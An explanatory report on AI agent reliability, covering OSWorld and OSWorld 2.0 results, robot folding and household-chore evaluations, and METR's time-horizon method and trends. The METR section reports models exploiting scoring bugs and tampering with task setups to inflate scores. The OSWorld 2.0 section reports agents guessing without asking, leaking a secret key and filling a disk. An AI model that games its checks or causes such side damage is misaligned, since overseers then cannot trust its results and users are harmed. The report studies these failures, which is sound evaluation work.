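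**Memory.** Long-context tests measure only one part of memory, the ability to retrieve an item from a very long text. On a version of OpenAI's MRCR test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. OpenAI's Codex harness now also lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session, where older models relied on repeated summaries. Better retrieval and the new feature should both help agents that forget. But an agent filling in a form has to realise unprompted that an email it read 200 steps earlier now matters, and MRCR doesn't test this because it specifies which item to retrieve.

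### OSWorld and WebArena

Early benchmarks of whole tasks used short ones. WebArena, from 2023, contains hundreds of everyday tasks on copies of familiar kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, according to HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* (2025). *OSWorld*, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, extended this approach to a whole desktop. It has 369 tasks, each with one script that sets up the machine and another that checks the result. People take a median of about two minutes per task.

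Agents now score near the top of this scale. *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025), which covers a version of OSWorld that also offers direct tool calls, lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 35.3% with 15 steps per task. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% with up to 100 steps and no coding tools on OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition that XLANG Lab introduced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's copy of the official results, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The gain is large, but the step budgets and tools differ too much to measure it exactly.

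Some of the remaining failures are caused by faults in the benchmarks. Of the 57 OSWorld failures that Dong and colleagues audited, eight were valid solutions that the checker rejected and two came from broken tasks. One task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, five of 23 failures were wrong verdicts, including one in which the agent had listed exactly the right book recommendations. Across all five benchmarks, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10 to 22%). As agents improve, such faults make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a rise in score from 86 to 90% is weak evidence of greater ability. The audit covered only failures, and wrongly awarded passes, like those described in the previous section, would raise scores.

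Agents score lower when a benchmark checks their intermediate steps as well as the final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges, calibrated on human annotations, to decide whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The main faults included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the current subgoal, so grounding remains a practical problem even for models that do well on ScreenSpot-Pro.

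### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, when agents were scoring above 80% on its predecessor and seemed to have nearly mastered desktop work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the earlier version. Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 steps per task when taking one action at a time.

One of the tasks is a harder version of the taxi receipt example in the first section. The agent has to file a travel claim in an old reimbursement portal, following a PDF guide. The evidence is spread across email receipts, a bank website and an earlier report that contains the employee's details. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent is supposed to ask the user about it.

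To make such tasks repeatable, Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, and a simulated user that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Most are programmed checks on the final state, and AI judges account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed each task before its release, and the team searched test runs for loopholes and wrongly rejected solutions.

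The benchmark reports both binary and partial scores. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a task counts as completed only if every checkpoint passes. The table shows results for five models, each in its best setting with up to 500 steps. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
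|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | about $50 |

With 108 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 20.6% result is roughly 8 points either way, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. The gap between completed work and partial progress is much larger than that margin. The last column also excludes the cost of identifying which attempts, about one in five, are finished.

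Yuan and colleagues found that the agents dropped requirements stated in the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They conclude that basic clicking and coding were not the main obstacle. The agents did worst when they had to infer the relevant facts, track them across many items or reconcile conflicting sources. In the travel claim, for instance, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but the report could still have wrong fields or missing documents.

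The agents also did little to repair their mistakes, with recovery and repair together taking less than 7% of every model's effort. More computation mostly led to partial progress. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 output tokens per task and Opus 4.8 about 224,000, but their partial scores were only five points apart.

### Why 72.6% is not comparable with 20.6%

OpenAI's launch page gives GPT-6 Astra a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, about 18 points above the 54.8% Opus 4.8 scored just over two months earlier. The 52-point gap between Astra's score and Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a less fair comparison because 20.6% is a full-completion rate. Even the 18-point gap is uncertain because the models attempted different sets of tasks. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks in the June release, while Astra's result comes from an August release of the offline set, which leaves out tasks that need internet access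 and may be easier or harder on average.

Partial scores and completion rates can't be converted into each other. An agent that passes seven of ten checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 70% but completes no tasks. An agent that finishes seven out of ten tasks and makes no progress on the rest has the same partial score and a completion rate of 70%. In the table above, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have nearly equal partial scores, but Opus 4.7 completed 40% more tasks. OpenAI's results table lists only a partial score for Astra, which is consistent with a very wide range of completion rates.

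Nearly all the newer figures are partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) and a tracker by Steel.dev collect them from several sources, and both mix developers' runs with runs by the benchmark's creators.

| Model | Partial score | Task set | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Probably modified tasks and grading | Yutori |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Offline | OpenAI |
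| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Offline | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | Not stated | Yutori |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Offline | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | Full | Yuan and colleagues |

The top score, 77.9%, is the least comparable with the others. It probably comes from Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1, which used modified tasks and grading, according to a footnote on OpenAI's page. The Opus 5 figure is better supported because, according to the same footnote, the benchmark's developers reproduced the Claude results on the offline set. Steel.dev warns against comparing OSWorld 2.0 scores with those from the original OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified, because the tasks, step budgets and metrics all differ.

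The step budget can also change how models compare. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Opus 4.7 had 20.3%, but with 500 steps both scored about 49%. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same Qwen model carried out the tasks, served as the AI judge and played the simulated user, so any blind spot in that model could affect both the work and the marking.

### Which screen tasks agents can handle

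Agents now usually succeed at short, self-contained tasks in one or two common programs, such as changing a setting or reformatting a document, when the instructions state everything needed and the result is visible on the screen. The main evidence is the 86.0% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, though it comes from a single run and still means about one failure in seven. That rate is good enough for work a person can check quickly. Agents also do well on tasks where the data has a clear structure that a script can edit, and GPT-5.5 got its best OSWorld 2.0 results on such tasks.

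Tasks that people finish quickly are often hard for agents. Among the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than half an hour, 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). For example, an agent working from occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up or spot a bad cut in a video, though people do both easily.

Long workflows remain the clearest weakness. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model that Yuan and colleagues plotted completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. Agents are also unreliable when a task changes while they are working on it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both averaged only about 45% partial credit on the ten tasks with mid-task updates. When a task required visual precision, such as building a part from a drawing,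 the result often looked right but was wrong. When a visa form needed financial evidence that was missing, weaker agents submitted the form incomplete, although they could have asked the user.

These diagnoses come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and higher partial scores suggest that some of the weaknesses have shrunk, though they probably haven't disappeared. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that a November 2026 benchmark covering Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web still found significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

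Agents can also do damage while completing the visible part of a task. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret access key, and another filled a disk that had about 398 MB left by downloading 372 MB of audio. Newer models may be more careful. On a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, using computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. The rates on ordinary office work could be quite different.

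## How dependable are robots run by multimodal models?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a multimodal model that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirts on the bed" and outputs motor commands. Like a computer-use agent, it observes and acts in a loop, but it uses camera images instead of screenshots, moves joints instead of a mouse, and runs the loop much faster.

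*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that controls a simulated household robot. The model is closely related to a VLA but also predicts the next few video frames. The robot has a camera on its head and one on each wrist, and software joins the three views into one picture of 336 × 224 pixels. The model receives this picture, two earlier ones from the past two seconds, the instruction and the current state of the joints. It returns a chunk of 32 commands that covers about 2.1 seconds. Each command has 23 numbers: three for the moving base, four for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. The robot carries out only part of each chunk before the model processes new images and returns another, which happens roughly 40 to 90 times per minute of simulated time.

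### Training, and what happens after a mistake

Developers usually train such models on demonstrations first. A person operates the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands, and the model learns to produce similar commands from similar images. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a contest for simulated household robots, gives entrants 20,000 such recordings, totalling 1,950 hours. Sunday, a Californian start-up that makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, instead records people doing chores in sensor gloves shaped like the robot's hands. The gloves cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026).

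Training demonstrations mostly show tasks going right. The 2025 contest winner points out in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* that the training set contained only successes and no recoveries. If a robot misses a cup by a centimetre, it is in a situation its training data didn't cover, and its next command is likely to be worse. Developers therefore add a second stage of training. They let the robot practise, collect its failures, and train the model to avoid or repair them. Sunday does this with robots on its own premises.

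Another option is to build the repair into the control software. Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FoldBack*, note that earlier folding systems may carry on after a missed grasp as if they were holding the cloth. Their system checks each grasp and, if it failed, moves back to its position before the grasp and tries a different spot. It folded correctly in 75.2% of attempts across 33 real garments, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method.

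Physical errors are harder to undo than software errors because nobody can restore a room from a saved copy. A broken glass can't be restored, and a shirt that slides behind the bed may be out of reach. Letting a robot learn by failing is also expensive and sometimes dangerous. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped one model's drawer trials after one attempt and another model's microwave trials after nine, for safety reasons.

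### The garment-folding result

Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the company's account of its own test, reports that its robot Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold clothes (99.1%). The test covered nine garment types and took place in homes that were new to Memo. The clothes started out crumpled, in a pile on the bed or in a basket, and the rooms, beds and lighting varied. Sunday used one fixed version of its ACT-2 model throughout and collected no training data in those homes. Clark reported the success rate in July 2026 in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research.

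An attempt counted as a success if Memo autonomously folded the garment and put it on the stack. One annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade. Neatness had a separate score, and 98.3% of the completed folds earned at least four out of five stars. Memo could retry, and the median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds, including retries.

Sunday did not report how often people intervened. Its definition of success excluded folds that needed a person's help, so at most seven of the 785 attempts involved help, assuming Sunday counted assisted attempts in the total.

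Seven failures in 785 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 98.2 to 99.6% for the success rate, if the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because attempts in one home share the same bed, lighting and wardrobe, and Sunday doesn't state how many homes it used. Some garment types had few attempts, such as blouses (18 successes out of 19) and sleeveless tops (7 out of 7), and the test didn't include socks or underwear. Still, Sunday set its grading rules in advance and published the evaluation videos, which is more than most robot companies' demonstrations offer.

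For a household, reliability per load of laundry matters more than reliability per garment. At a 99.1% success rate per garment, a load of 15 has about an 87% chance of being finished without a failure, so roughly one load in eight would need attention.

Sunday has since placed Memo with families. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, relays the company's figures from 20 homes: 121 folding jobs, 1,860 garments, no hardware failures, and 99.8% of task time without remote control. Human takeovers averaged less than three minutes. If Memo worked at the same speed as in July, it folded for about 72 hours, with people in control for just under nine minutes. That implies at least three takeovers, or one per 24 hours of folding, and more if each was brief. A robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone taking over, so the 99.8% isn't a success rate.

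### Tests by other groups

Success rates are far lower in outside tests, which cover other models and a much wider range of tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared seven models in pairs on real robots, in more than 600 episodes run by evaluators at seven academic institutions. This is a good way to rank models under varied conditions, but the top-ranked model can still fail most of its tasks.

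RoboColosseum uses the same kind of comparison and also reports how often robots complete their tasks. In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. At each site, an evaluator made up a feasible task using the objects at hand, and two models that hadn't been trained for the task attempted it in turn. The evaluator didn't know which models they were. No system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any of six categories, such as picking up objects, opening things or handling cloth. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

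In a second set of tests, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations per task, which staff had recorded on the same robot at the same site. It then attempted five tasks per robot, 25 times each.

| Robot | Best model's success rate | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% |

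The company Physical Intelligence designed the model π0.5 partly for work in unfamiliar homes. It did well here after practice, but often fell just short. It got a laptop lid at least almost closed in all 25 attempts, but fully closed it in only 17. On-site practice probably explains much of the gap between these rates and the 13% ceiling, though the tasks differed too. The study did not test any of Google DeepMind's robot models.

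Memo didn't take part either. Its 99.1% doesn't conflict with the 13%, because Sunday refined one skill until it worked in new places, while Nguyen and colleagues tested general models on whatever tasks evaluators thought of. Ai2, a research institute that employs some of the study's authors and whose MolmoAct2 was among the models tested, writes that most systems are still far from being able to load a dishwasher dependably for hours.

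The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer chores in simulation, which take a person nearly six minutes on average and can involve several rooms. Entrants receive 200 demonstrations of each chore, but the final ranking uses hidden instances of those chores. The winner completed 12.4% of attempts on 50 chores, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). A year later, with 100 chores and a tighter time limit, the winner completed 48.2%, as He and colleagues report. That is fast progress, although a simulator leaves out worn motors, cloth that slips unexpectedly, and much else that goes wrong in a real kitchen.

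In the same simulator, π0.5's performance varied widely from chore to chore. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that a version trained on all the chores earned at least 75% of the available partial credit on 13 of them and none on eight. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 attempts at five chores, while a larger system that coordinated separately trained skills completed 37.

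General-purpose models have also become competitive at controlling robots. In RoboColosseum, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 got further than a vision-language-action (VLA) model in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less far in 265. However, they can be slow and expensive. He et al. cite a team that used Astra to complete 37% of the BEHAVIOR chores with one attempt at each. Each chore took an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes, including preparation.

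### How a demonstration can mislead

Like the expense-claim video in the first section, genuine footage of a robot's success can leave out its failures, because an editor can pick the best take. He and colleagues measured how much similar selection raised their own BEHAVIOR results. Their system completed 40.9% of attempts in ordinary evaluation. When they kept only the best result for each test situation from all their past runs, the figure was 79.5%. They call this an optimistic upper bound, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids entrants from submitting results assembled this way.

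Milder forms of selection can affect reported scores too. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a 45.4% success rate for a system called A²-MEAS on the contest's public test situations, but the contest entry of that name scored 32.0% on the hidden ones. The developers may have tuned the system on the situations they could see, though the two versions may also have differed. The system from He and colleagues scored about the same on both sets, so a drop isn't inevitable.

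It is hard to tell from a video whether a robot can work only in a familiar setting. Sunday trained a version of its model without the broad glove data, using only examples from its own premises. The model folded 96% of garments there and 14% in new settings, with 50 attempts for each figure. A video of it on the company's premises would have looked almost as good as one of the finished product.

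Careful preparation can have a similar effect. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which a humanoid searched three rooms, moved a couch and ended with a salute. The developers had scripted the sequence of behaviours. They calculated that even if each behaviour worked 90% of the time, the whole run would succeed less than half the time, and the behaviours were less reliable than that. They think the demonstration worked because they had set up and tested the starting conditions thoroughly.

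People routinely operate robots remotely to record most of the demonstrations used for training. Footage of a remotely operated robot looks the same as footage of an autonomous one, but it shows only what the arms and grippers can do and provides no evidence about the model. Some companies therefore say which kind of footage they are showing. For example, Generalist's *Research Preview* states that the robots in its videos are fully autonomous. Viewers have to trust the company on this, and a robot should count as autonomous only if nobody takes over, even briefly, when it gets stuck.

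Speeding up a video hides how slow a robot is and how often it hesitates. At eight times normal speed, Memo's median fold would appear to take 17 seconds, and a fumbled grasp with two retries could look like one smooth movement.

### Figures that would settle the question

Assessing a robot's dependability starts with the number of successes over consecutive attempts, with every attempt counted. Fifty successes in a row would make a failure rate above 6% unlikely (at 95% confidence), and 300 would make a rate above 1% unlikely. Consecutive attempts also expose faults that build up, such as a gripper that slowly loses its calibration. A later section covers pass^k, a more formal measure of repeated success.

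The number of interventions per hour indicates how much human work remains. Evaluations should also state what counts as an intervention and how long one lasts on average, since help can mean a remote takeover, a spoken hint or someone picking a sock off the floor. If each robot needs three minutes of help per hour, one operator could look after at most 20 robots, and fewer in practice because two will sometimes get stuck at once.

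Finally, a developer should report performance in new places, along with any training or setup the robot needed there. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports the same percentage for Generalist's robots as Sunday does for Memo. But the two percentages measure different things, because GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for its reported tasks, while Memo had no extra training for each home, according to Sunday, which competes with Generalist.

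The number of places where a robot is tested matters as much as the number of attempts, and so does how much its success rate varies between places. If a robot folds laundry perfectly in 19 homes and fails one time in five in the twentieth, its average success rate across the homes is still 99%, but the twentieth family has to check every pile.

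## How long a task can an agent finish on its own?

Success rates from different benchmarks, such as OSWorld and the much longer OSWorld 2.0, can't be compared directly. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, proposed using the time a skilled person needs to do a task as a common unit.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the X% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about X% of the time. For example, METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

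A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes people, though readers often think it means that the agent can work unattended for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the agent may finish in half an hour. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The word "serial" excludes work that many people could share. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

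An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR makes only six runs per task, so succeeding or failing every time doesn't mean the agent always would. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still pass all six runs about half the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53).

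### From human times to a curve

METR's procedure has five steps.

1. It assembles tasks that software can score. The first suite, which METR described in the paper's original version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 16 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

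2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

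3. It runs the agent. METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks, then makes six independent runs on each task in a larger set, or about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores.

4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 1 down to 0, to the agent's results:

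P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply the probability of success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the probability is one half.

5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

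Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example of how the two horizons determine the whole curve. On the first suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The odds of success fall from four to one at the 80% horizon to even at the 50% horizon, so their natural logarithm falls by 1.39 over those 3.42 doublings, a slope of about 0.41 per doubling. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds that Opus 4.5 completes it therefore fall by about a third.

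The same formula gives a task length for any other success rate. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to one, which puts the task length 7.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about two minutes. This value is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and it assumes the curve keeps its shape where METR has not checked it.

### What happens at 95%

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

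P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

With a half-life of 289 minutes, the risk is about 0.24% per minute. The two models agree at 50% and then separate.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% (extrapolated) | about 2 minutes | about 21 minutes |

The logistic curve and Ord's model also differ on long tasks. For a task of about 19 hours, four times Opus 4.5's horizon, the logistic curve predicts a 31% chance of success and Ord's model predicts 6%.

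Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute suits work in which any slip ruins the result, such as the run of 30 perfect clicks described earlier. It doesn't fit Opus 4.5's results well, since it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and the actual figure is 27. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5's results, with a third of tasks always solved and a third never solved, show how large those differences can be. If an agent fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length and succeeds at some very long ones, its success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk per minute would predict.

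A statistical re-analysis gives a further reason to distrust both 95% figures. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, although it rises almost steadily elsewhere. The range between Opus 4.5's 80% horizon and its extrapolated 95% horizon falls almost exactly within that flat region. If Fithian is right, the model probably succeeds on two-minute tasks only slightly more often than on 27-minute ones, and it may not reach 95% at any length METR can usefully test.

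The flat region also makes 80% horizons sensitive to small changes in success rate. Where the true curve is nearly level, a model's 80% horizon can appear to jump from a few minutes to half an hour when its success rate on short tasks rises from 79% to 81%.

### The series from 2023 to 2026

The table below combines figures from METR, Lee and The Decoder. The figures come from different versions of the task suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

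| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | upper limit above 20 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

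From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 has only a modest effect on this estimate. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the model's true horizon were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours. Growth is very fast in either case, but the data are not enough to show whether it has recently sped up.

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon grows have varied with the period and the tasks. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024 (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell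 within the old confidence intervals. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series but 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold and 17-fold a year, respectively, so forecasts depend heavily on which period the forecaster extends.

Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models across almost the whole range from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40. That tenfold gain therefore required less improvement than the 18-fold gain from o1 to Opus 4.6, which happened in only 14 months. If anything, progress since the end of 2024 has been more impressive than the straight line on METR's graph suggests.

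In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its curves, the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme when there is little data. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This probably explains why METR's Joel Becker told Lee that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, while Lee's article gives 12. The reduction is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it shows that results near the top of the range depend partly on modelling choices.

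By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. Unless a benchmark includes tasks that a model fails, it can't put an upper limit on the model's estimated horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and Lee reports that the hardest in the current suite take about 30 hours. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon to about 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

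Forecasters had few ways to test their predictions on this scale. In early 2026, a METR employee predicted in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The task suite in use at the time could not have confirmed or refuted that prediction.

### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also has to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models had exploited bugs in its scoring code or interfered with the task setup to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models could identify this behavior as something users did not want.

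METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-2026 model, because the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. Each figure reflects a different treatment, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

The formula shows why the choice has such a large effect. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks, an agent passes 40% of its runs honestly, cheats in 20% and fails 40%. Suppose also that its curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, 0.41 per doubling.

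| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate at 8 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 4 hours |

One scoring rule changes the success rate by 20 percentage points and the time horizon by a factor of four. At the pace of recent years, that difference in time horizon equals six months or more of apparent progress.

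On any benchmark, counting runs in which the model cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and counting them as failures may understate its ability. Excluding those runs avoids both errors only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve without cheating, but it probably cheats more on tasks it finds difficult.

### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to these problems with TH2, a second generation of the method. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

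METR's new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. On tasks that software can check, the time horizon is still growing exponentially. It now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten in a year.

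Longer tasks supply the missing upper limit but make the human times used for comparison less reliable. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. When nobody has been timed on a task, METR has to estimate how long a person would need.

If METR's time estimates for the longest tasks were all double the true times, the measured horizon of a model near the top of the range would also be about double its true value. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the model would look 3.6 months more advanced than it is. The error could also distort the trend across models, because older models' horizons depend on shorter tasks, whose times were measured rather than estimated.

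The update also adds a set of tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR itself labels newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

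The statements can both be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using. The first suggests that models can't do the work at all, whereas METR's labels suggest that they have improved within a year from plainly inadequate to marginal. That is substantial progress on a task that developers can't easily train for. The labels deserve more weight than the paraphrase because they come from the people who did the scoring, but they are too coarse to support a doubling time.

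In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret than a low score in programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Competent philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so a model's score partly depends on whose judgements METR used as the standard.

The gap between the two kinds of task probably reflects how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where the outcome may take months to appear and people may still disagree about it. Much of AI research consists of such choices, which is why METR included them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who helped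 build the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

### Tidy tasks

Critics of the graph have objected most often to the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases his argument on differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real work. Software can score all of METR's tasks, none of them involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment stays the same unless the agent changes it. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and that their goals can change partway through.

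These features affect how agents fail. On OSWorld 2.0, agents often missed messages that arrived during a task and guessed when they should have asked a person. They had almost no opportunity to make those mistakes on METR's original suite.

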